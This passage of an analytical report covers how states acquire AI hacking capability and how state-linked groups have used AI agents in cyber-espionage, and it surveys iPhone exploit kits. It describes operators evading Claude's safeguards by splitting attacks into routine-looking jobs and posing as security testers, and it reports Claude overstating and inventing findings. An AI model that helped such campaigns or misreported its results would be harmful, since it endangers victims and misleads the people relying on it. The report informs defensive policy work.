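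Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. In the same article, an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

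#### What the student learns

Anthropic reports that a student model trained on exchanges copied from a teacher model, a process called distillation, picks up the teacher's general reasoning and can gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about hacking. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over. AsiaOne notes, however, that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power.

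The ability to build exploits may be one of the harder things to copy from another model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports allegations that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still scored poorly on exploit tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation itself explains the weakness. One plausible mechanism is that the American models' safeguards block the last steps of an attack, so the training data contains few examples of them. Moonshot may instead have had less computing power for this kind of training, and the test results are consistent with either explanation.

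The best evidence that safeguards hinder the copying of a model's skills comes from Zhipu. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of vulnerabilities into practice hacking problems and looked for a strong model to solve them. According to Anthropic, they tried its Fable model first but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. They judged the safeguards to be weaker on another American company's top model and on Claude Opus 4.6, so they switched to the other company's model and used Opus mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic's precautions protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from getting the training data it wanted. When several companies' models have the same skill, how easily others can copy it depends on the least protected model.

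The delay on this route is a few months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. As of June, about four months after Opus 4.6 came out, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that ability came from distillation.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, including abilities the developer never released to the public. They can run it unobserved on their own computers and train it further until it stops refusing requests. At the time of the theft, the thief has caught up with the developer and may have a more capable model than the public does. The copy becomes outdated as the developer builds better models, so the thief has to steal again to keep up.

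The standard analysis of this threat is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues wrote in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and proposed five security levels. Each level should stop most attacks by a certain class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
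| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

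A state that badly wanted a frontier model would belong in the bottom row. To stop it, Nevo and colleagues say developers would need to train models on completely isolated networks, run them on special hardware that answers requests without exposing the weights, and physically limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In 2024 they judged that no company could yet reach this level of security, level 5, and that getting there would take years and probably need help from national security agencies.

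Limits on outgoing data work because the file is so large. American developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes. A thief could send this out in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it would take 26 days, giving defenders far more time to notice. Such limits are hard to apply because companies serve millions of customers from copies of the weights in many data centres, all with heavy legitimate traffic.

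Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 as part of a wider tightening of security. Under its policy at the time, these protections were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so they excluded the most capable attackers in RAND's ranking.

None of the best-known incidents involved a state stealing a frontier model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. Weights have also leaked without hacking, as in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA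 model to approved researchers and someone posted it publicly online within about a week.

In testimony to the US House committee on China in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed conventional theft and espionage alongside distillation, and warned that Chinese methods would tend to escalate towards operations heavily backed by the security services. The cases above include no confirmed theft, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a government that had succeeded would have strong reason to keep quiet.

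### Downloading an open-weight model

A state that can't steal a model can most easily get its own by downloading one with published weights. It doesn't need an account with the developer, but it does need enough computing power to run the model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that means having a cluster of specialised chips or finding a company willing to rent one out. Once the state has the weights on its machines, the developer can't see how it uses them, withdraw them or enforce any safeguard.

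In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes examined how much hacking ability such a download would provide. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and before Moonshot published its weights. The testers used ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws and the UK institute's 32-step simulated company network:

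| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did better on the network than on the exploits, completing all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

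The simulated network was an easy target in some respects. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure that at least one route of attack would work. The comparison also overstates how well the American models would perform for ordinary customers, because they were tested without the safeguards those customers face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not need to be removed, since they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

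TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. A licence may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but it seems unlikely to restrain a foreign intelligence service.

In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch uses a combined index of hacking tests, so its figure doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's or show that the gap has widened since July.

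In May, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed models overall. If hacking skills do take longer to spread than others, the closed developers' safeguards may be one reason, since they make those skills harder to distil. Zhipu's trouble with Fable fits this explanation, though one case can't establish it.

A gap of six or seven months is short, since many phones go without updates for longer. It also means that restricting a model only delays the spread of its abilities. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if the gap holds, a model of roughly similar strength would be free to download by about November. The gap is an average, and it could be shorter or longer for specific tasks. Kimi K3, for example, failed to finish a single Chrome exploit in July.

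GLM-5.3 can already do some of this work. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before they send the update to users, so even people who install every update immediately are exposed in the interval. Epoch reported on October 29 that it had used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once.

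The one clear opportunity for policy on this route is before the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer could first test the model for hacking ability, and hold it back or leave some skills out of its training. After publication, the only controls left are on the computers needed to run the model, and a state hacking unit needs far fewer of those than a company with millions of customers.

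### Training a model at home

Training a frontier model from scratch takes many advanced chips, electricity, data and scarce engineers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that keeping up with the best models costs two to three and a half times as much each year as the year before, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. Russia, Iran and North Korea therefore have little prospect of building a frontier model themselves, though they could adapt someone else's.

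In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and China has reasons to hide some of its own. Still, the imbalance fits what Chinese developers describe. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could reuse the result of a single expensive query to an American model. American limits on chip sales cause much of China's shortage of computing power, and in November Washington announced that it would tighten them.

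A chip shortage slows the training of the next general model and limits how many customers a company can serve. It would do less to stop a government from specialising a model it already has. The state could start with an open-weight model and train it to build exploits, a task where a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. A developer might assemble the training material as Zhipu's researchers did, by making practice problems from public vulnerability records. This training would still take considerable computing power, but a government can give its hacking unit priority over other users.

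If a state trained a capable model in secret, people outside its government might not know. All estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models rely on models that testers can access, so a state with a secret model could be better at hacking than public tests suggest. American developers also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the published one. Commercial pressure and the prestige of leading the open-weight rankings encourage Chinese companies to release their best models, but neither applies to a model built for an intelligence agency.

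#### China's rule on reporting flaws

Chinese law also gives the state a supply of security flaws that it could feed to such a model. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers need special permission to publish a flaw before a fix is ready, and they may not share unpublished details with any foreign organisation except the manufacturer.

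The ministry has penalised slow reporting. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that many internet services rely on, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended the division from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not informing the authorities quickly enough.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced the reports and concluded that they reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign espionage. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rule probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days. That increase is circumstantial evidence, since the groups were also becoming more skilled and could find flaws without the reports.

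AI would make each report more useful to the agency that receives it. Manufacturers often need weeks to write and distribute a fix. An agency that received a description of the flaw on the second day could give it to a model. If the model produced an exploit within days, the agency could use it for most of the time before the fix arrived. The results with GLM-5.3 suggest that this doesn't require a frontier model. The foreign manufacturer would not be able to tell that anyone was developing an exploit.

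### The five routes compared

A state can combine these routes. It could use Claude under a false name for routine work, where discovery would cost it little, and keep a downloaded model for exploits it wants to hide. It could also improve the downloaded model with answers from Claude. Blocking one route would therefore do less than its own row in this table implies:

| Route | Delay behind the best public models | Cost to the state | What the developer can see | Where policy could act |
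| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False accounts and stolen keys | None, but restricted models stay out of reach | Low | Every request, if it knows which ones to examine | Identity checks, protection of keys, action against resellers |
| Distillation | Probably several months | Moderate: many queries, then training | Unusual volume and patterns, but nothing after the copying | Hiding the model's reasoning, equally strong safeguards across companies |
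| Theft of weights | None at first, then growing | Up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation | Possibly the break-in, but not the later use | Security at developers and their data centres |
| Open-weight download | About four to seven months in hacking | Free to download, with computers to buy or rent | Nothing | Tests and decisions before publication |
| Training at home | Unknown for secret models | Very high from scratch, much lower when adapting open weights | Nothing | Access to advanced chips |

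## What state-linked hackers have done with AI so far

The first detailed account of a state-linked group using an AI model to carry out most of an attack came out in November 2025. That group had to build its own software for this. A year later, several state-linked groups were using a program that anyone could download for free.

### GTG-1002: a campaign run mostly by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and named GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

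The operators built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools. Once an operator entered a target, the program split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were doing defensive tests.

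People stepped in at a few points to decide whether to exploit a weakness, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

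That estimate is probably less exact than it sounds. Anthropic can see only what happens in Claude, so it can't measure the time the operators spent on work elsewhere, such as building the program. The small share of the work left to people included choosing the targets, which matters a great deal to a spy agency.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group seems to have passed the access it did gain to other teams for longer-term spying.

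Anthropic says without qualification that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. But its report doesn't include the evidence for this, or any technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment.

### GTG-20006: rebuilding malware when defenders find it

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, which used Claude at every stage of its work, targeted more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies. The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

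GTG-20006 had also automated the work of keeping its malware undetected, which normally takes hackers a lot of effort. Security companies study new malware and update their products to recognise it, so hackers then have to write something different. The group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if any did, change and rebuild it until none did. Anthropic thinks that, at least in theory, capable groups can now get around detections faster than defenders can produce them, but it gives no figures for the speed of either side.

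AI also set up the group's web domains, sent phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Human operators directed the intrusions and refined the agents' instructions. The group took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

Some of this work targeted phones. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels and redirected guests to its own servers, which used fake prompts to try to trick them into installing malware for Windows, Android or iOS. Its main targets were people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. Its tools included DarkSword, the iPhone exploit chain from the Ukrainian website attacks. DarkSword's code had leaked, so its presence in the group's toolkit is not evidence that Claude can build phone exploits.

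The group also read some victims' WhatsApp messages without taking over their phones, by linking its own browsers to their accounts as extra devices. It turned off read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice. The targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator speaks Russian, and the targets are ones that Russia would want. Microsoft had separately described the hotel attacks in July, which supports part of Anthropic's account. This is reasonably good evidence of Russian state hacking, though "consistent with" is weaker than a firm identification.

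### GTG-10007: students with an exploit workshop

The third group, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and two were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries.

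The operators' most striking activity was what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. They gave Claude the internal software of network appliances, the equipment that connects and protects a company's network. Agents reverse engineered the software, searched it for flaws much as Mythos Preview had, and tested each exploit on a copy of the product in the operators' lab. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

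Google's count of 90 zero-days for 2025 isn't directly comparable, because it covers only flaws used in real attacks. Many of the group's finds may have been false alarms or of little use. But the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. They also built working exploits for several families of appliances and tried them against equipment belonging to a number of governments. Anthropic doesn't say that any of these attempts succeeded.

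The appliance work is relevant to phones and home devices because the group did not have the manufacturers' source code. Its results suggest that patient operators with a good test lab can partly make up for models' weakness at reverse engineering.

People mainly developed the system, read its output and took over once there was a way into a network. The group stole students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public material such as American military documents and contract notices.

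The link to the Chinese state is weak. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage and says the public material the operators collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it names no sponsor. It also says the operators worked hands-on only against victims inside China, which would be strange for a foreign intelligence operation. They could have been contractors, or students collecting exploits to sell or to impress an employer. If no government was behind them, the case is better evidence of how easy this work has become than of what states are doing.

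### Artex: the method becomes a free download

GTG-1002 had to write the software that coordinated its copies of Claude. By the summer of 2026, hackers could get similar software ready-made. Artex is an open-source program that uses teams of AI agents to test a network's defences. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), Artex came out in July and attackers were misusing it within weeks.

The early users of Artex included hackers whom nobody has identified. On October 7, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which the hackers stole data. GitHub, which had hosted Artex, no longer carried it after October 8, but this did little to stop its spread. A search of internet records found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first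 appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

#### Storm-0940

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*, published on October 21, 2026, reported the first state-linked case, in which a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers. Hackers who compromise a supplier like this can also reach its customers.

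The group tried to break into hundreds of organisations, as Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. Most attempts failed, but Microsoft says the group gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many" organisations. In several cases, it did so within three hours of choosing the target. Microsoft is well placed to report on the break-ins because it can see much of what happens in its customers' cloud accounts, but the attribution to the Chinese state is Microsoft's own judgement.

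#### Vapor Panda

Eight days later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second Chinese group, Vapor Panda, which used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days starting on October 17. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists as targets foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power.

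This is the best-documented of the cases because the attackers mistakenly left the server that controlled their agents open to the internet at times, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of what the agents had done. A main agent passed work to planner and worker agents, which recorded their findings in a shared store. When one way into a network failed, the agents tried another. In a single intrusion, the planner agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $1,400.

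The human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important moments with instructions in Chinese. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the operator gave the agents access keys that someone had copied from a Greek government mail server in 2022. Nobody seems to have changed the keys since, and the agents used them to read officials' email.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a hidden program that let them back in. They also tried to guess passwords at 12 or more others. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the campaign got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, but notes that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

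CrowdStrike has known of the group since 2021 and believes it works for the Chinese state. The attribution therefore rests on years of records as well as the transcripts, but the records all come from one company.

Vapor Panda ran Artex mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Anthropic ended GTG-1002's use of Claude by banning its accounts, but no American company could cut off a group's access to DeepSeek that way.

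#### Other groups, and Google's reports

By late November the list was longer. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that misused the program. They include Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet ("Sleet" is Microsoft's label for North Korean groups) and the Chinese groups Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda shares features with Earth Estries, which other researchers have linked to Salt Typhoon, so CrowdStrike and Microsoft may partly be describing the same people.

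Google's reports show how quickly this happened. On September 8, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the most advanced attackers were beginning to move from asking a model questions to using agents. Less than two months later, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on recovering from highly automated intrusions. The report on exploit_agent, the automated patch-exploiting system, followed in mid-November. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. Google has published nothing that ties exploit_agent to a state.

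### The government warnings

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The Centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

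The FBI issued *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on December 5. The warning is about Artex and similar programs, not AI that is smarter than people. The title is misleading because an executive order directs American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

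The FBI says attackers have used these programs since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. It doesn't name any state, group or victim, or say how many attacks there were. CISA, the American agency that helps defend civilian networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The warnings are good evidence that the problem extends beyond the customers of a few security companies, but we can't tell from them how much of it states are responsible for.

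The FBI also says that AI agents quickly combine several small configuration mistakes, none of them serious alone, until they control a system. It therefore advises organisations to first fix the mistakes that lead to important systems, and to cut off stolen accounts automatically because people react too slowly.

### How much AI added

Most of these campaigns broke into only a small part of what they attacked:

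| Group | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins | Link to a state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful | China, on Anthropic's word |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | At least 8 | Probably Russia |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 | At least 3 | None established |
| Storm-0940 | Hundreds | "Many", but a minority | China, according to Microsoft |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | 9 | China, according to CrowdStrike |

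The counts of known break-ins are minimums, and each company counts targets in its own way, so success rates can't be compared across rows. Still, a headline figure of 200 organisations refers to those the attackers targeted, and CrowdStrike confirmed that they got into nine and were active inside.

The methods were mostly old, and competent hackers could have done the same work without AI. GTG-1002 used public tools, and Vapor Panda used keys that should have been changed years earlier. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes how the China-aligned group Earth Krahang used AI to improve a public exploit for a flaw in a WordPress plugin, so that it could search for large numbers of vulnerable sites automatically.

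The companies reporting these cases also have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic benefits when people believe that its models are powerful and that it monitors their use closely, while Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell protection against attacks like these. These interests are a reason to be careful with phrases such as "fundamental shift" and with estimates nobody else can check, but a weaker reason to doubt the basic facts. Anthropic admitted that hackers had used its product to spy on governments and that the product had given them false information. CrowdStrike reached similar findings from different evidence about a different model. The FBI bases its description on its own investigations and on victims' reports.

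Even though the methods are old, AI seems to have helped, mostly by easing the shortage of skilled operators. CrowdStrike concludes that Artex let a small team go after more targets than it could have handled manually, but didn't change what the group was trying to do. Anthropic likewise argues that AI is dangerous more because it speeds up every stage of an attack than because of the exploits that many commentators worry about.

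A smaller campaign shows the difference in speed between hacking by hand and hacking with AI. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Chinese-speaking hackers using another open-source program, CyberStrikeAI, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then went quiet for two weeks. After they installed their AI-controlled program, it secured its access to the machine and surveyed it within two minutes. Within three or four days, the hackers had the accounts that control the whole network. Kaspersky didn't link them to any known group.

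Measuring how much AI added would require a controlled comparison of similar groups with and without it, or of one group before and after it adopted the tools. None of this evidence provides one. The closest is CrowdStrike's observation that Vapor Panda's list of targets grew when it first used AI, but the group could also have received new orders or more staff that month.

There is less evidence that AI has given state hackers vulnerabilities they would not otherwise have had. GTG-10007's zero-days would be the best example if the group had a state behind it and its exploits had worked on real targets. In a clearer case, a French-speaking activist worked with Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw and used it to take over at least four websites. If one person can do that, a state agency surely can, and it would have better reasons to hide it.

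### Phones, cars and home devices

All five campaigns in the table targeted organisations, and none was a mass attack on consumer devices. The closest was GTG-20006, which targeted particular hotel guests. Lookout reported no sign of AI in the DarkSword exploits themselves.

Investigators would need unusual evidence to show that a mass attack depended on AI. A finished exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so a victim's phone may not reveal which did. Investigators would need the attackers' own records, as in the Vapor Panda case, or logs from the model's developer. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines and secured their servers properly, investigators would have neither.

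An attacker may also be able to reach many devices without exploiting each one. Anthropic describes ShinyHunters affiliates who used Claude in a series of break-ins, including one at an energy company. They claimed this break-in let them remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim. If it is true, access to one company's systems let them control chargers in many homes without finding a flaw in the chargers themselves.

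## Phones

Taking over a phone through a web page is harder than most of those break-ins, because the phone's designers assume that some of its software will fail and put more barriers behind it.

### What protects a phone

The browser's sandbox lets a web page's code draw the page and contact websites, but not open the phone's messages or photos.

Apps have sandboxes too, so a weather app can't read WhatsApp's files. An app also has to ask the owner before it uses the camera, microphone or location. A hacker can get these permissions without an exploit by persuading the owner to grant them. Russian hackers use both malicious apps of this kind and exploits against Ukrainian soldiers and officials, according to a Ukrainian government study described in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026).

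The kernel enforces both the sandboxes and the permissions, so an attacker who controls it can ignore every permission the owner has refused.

The processor also checks for tampering. Programs store memory addresses that determine which code runs next, and attackers try to overwrite them. Since 2018, iPhone chips have been able to add a cryptographic signature to such an address and reject it if the signature is wrong, which Apple calls pointer authentication.

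A web attack on a phone needs a flaw in the browser, a way past the processor's checks, a way out of the sandbox and a flaw in the kernel. If an attack had five steps and each worked nine times out of ten, the whole attack would work only about 59% of the time. Patching any one of the flaws also stops the attack until the attacker finds a replacement.

### DarkSword

DarkSword crosses all of these layers on iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It uses five of its six flaws on any one phone, because two are alternatives in Safari's JavaScript engine and the iOS version determines which one the attack uses. The first of the five gives the attacker control inside the browser, the second defeats pointer authentication, and the other three let the attacker out of the sandbox and into the kernel. Roshan and Stein count three of the six as zero-days.

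Google Threat Intelligence Group found three sets of early users, each with its own software for stealing data once the chain had worked:

| User | Where and when | What the malware could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNC6748, Google's label for an unidentified group | Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Copy messages and location history, take screenshots, record through the microphone |
| Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | Turkey, November 2025; Malaysia, January 2026 | Copy files and app data, run further code |
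| UNC6353, the suspected Russian group | Ukraine, December 2025 to March 2026 | Copy a large set of data once, then stop |

All of them delivered DarkSword through web pages. UNC6748 built a site that imitated Snapchat, then sent victims to the real Snapchat so they wouldn't notice the attack. When a visitor arrived in Chrome, the page tried to reopen itself in Safari, apparently because UNC6748 had no exploit for Chrome.

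The Russian group's malware was the simplest of the three, but it still copied passwords, contacts, call logs, location history, notes, calendars, health records, cryptocurrency wallets, and data from iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram. It then deleted crash reports that might have revealed the attack. It could not keep monitoring the phone, so the group got only the data on it at the time of the visit.

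The groups seem to have used different versions of the kit. UNC6748 could attack iOS 18.7 by late November, but the Russian group's version still couldn't in March. Google also found signs that some of UNC6748's code was months old when the group used it. This would make sense if a supplier had sold the kit to several buyers and not all of them received its updates, though Google hasn't identified the supplier.

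When researchers disclosed DarkSword in March, iVerify estimated that 14.2% of iPhone users, or about 221.5 million iPhones, were vulnerable. This is the lower end of the range quoted at the start, and it counts all vulnerable phones, whether or not they were hacked.

### Coruna and its unknown author

Coruna can attack iPhones whose iOS versions are too old for DarkSword to attack. Its 23 exploits form five complete chains for iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Google considers this collection the kit's main technical value, and says the most advanced exploits use previously unpublished techniques.

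Google recovered the whole kit only after it had passed from a surveillance company's customer to the suspected Russian group and then to criminals in China. The kit's developers named it Coruna.

That sequence shows who used the kit but not who wrote it. Google says it is unclear how Coruna passed from one user to the next. A surveillance company may have resold it, an employee may have taken it, or one user may have copied it from another's server. The quality of the code suggests that well-funded professionals wrote it, but they could equally have worked for a surveillance company, a defence contractor or a government agency.

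The Russian group may have got exploits from the same market before. Lecigne found that the hackers who attacked the Mongolian government websites in 2023 and 2024 used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO, two companies that sell spyware to governments. Google suspects that these hackers work for the Russian state. A state that can get exploits this way has less need for an AI model to write them.

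### What criminals did with the leaked kits

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An Instagram ad was all it took* that a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub within a week of the March disclosure. Criminals could then adapt it without paying anyone. A variant called P7 existed by October and can steal stored passwords and wallet data and accept remote commands, according to Jungco (2026) in *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*.

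There are signs that someone has used a language model to adapt both DarkSword and Coruna. DarkSword would be fairly easy for a model to adapt because it is written entirely in JavaScript, one of the most common programming languages. The Russian group's copy also contained the developers' comments and debugging messages. Connecting such a kit to a new server or changing what it steals is ordinary programming and takes much less skill than finding the flaws it exploits. But a model's help matters if it lets people use a professional kit without understanding it.

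Criminals have also found ways to reach far more people than a hacked court website could. An operation called DeadTag bought lapsed domains that online shops and other websites still loaded scripts from, and used them to redirect visitors. It controlled more than 660 of these domains. The sites still loading scripts from them received an estimated 135 million visits a month, though only some visitors were redirected and only some of those had a vulnerable iPhone. On November 16, a separate attack hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations, and its iPhone stage used both Coruna and DarkSword.

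The criminals seem to want to attack newer phones as well. Roshan and Stein obtained leaked code from MoldyRoost, the advertising operation. The code selects one of four exploit kits for each iOS version from 13.0 to 26. Besides Coruna and DarkSword, it lists a kit called SilkPath for the versions between those two kits' ranges, and one called GhostWave for phones already patched against DarkSword. The code refers to a GhostWave file for iOS 26.3. The leak didn't include that file or SilkPath's, so the code shows what the operators planned or claimed to have but doesn't show that either kit works.

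### The Russian campaign against iPhones and Android

The Russia-linked campaign that Sekoia disclosed on November 4 shows that a state can target iOS and Android users using only flaws that have already been patched. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* (2026) links the campaign to APT29, also known as Midnight Blizzard, the group that Anthropic's GTG-20006 resembles. Sekoia has "moderate to high confidence" in this attribution (quoted in Markovic's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits*, 2026).

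The attackers reached some phones by hacking legitimate websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer, an American chemical industry association and a far-right European party. They also built lookalikes of other sites, such as that of a luxury hotel near several British government buildings. The lookalikes displayed the real sites' pages, so a visitor would have seen nothing odd.

The third way reached the most people. From August 27 to September 3, the attackers controlled a tracking script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian company that measures website traffic. Thousands of websites load this script, including those of the Ukrainian army, its special forces and drone manufacturers. During that week, each site delivered the attackers' code without being hacked itself.

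The code collected nearly 400 details about a visitor's phone and browser and sent them to the attackers' server, according to Helme (2026), in *One Hijacked Analytics Script, and Russian iPhone Exploits on Thousands of Websites*. If the phone was out of date in the right way, the server replied with an exploit chain for that version. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) lists three chains:

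| Phone | Flaws used | Data taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone with iOS 16.7 | Two | Cookies, which can give access to online accounts |
| iPhone with iOS 18.5 | Five, from DarkSword | Messages, passwords, photos, contacts, notes, health data and more |
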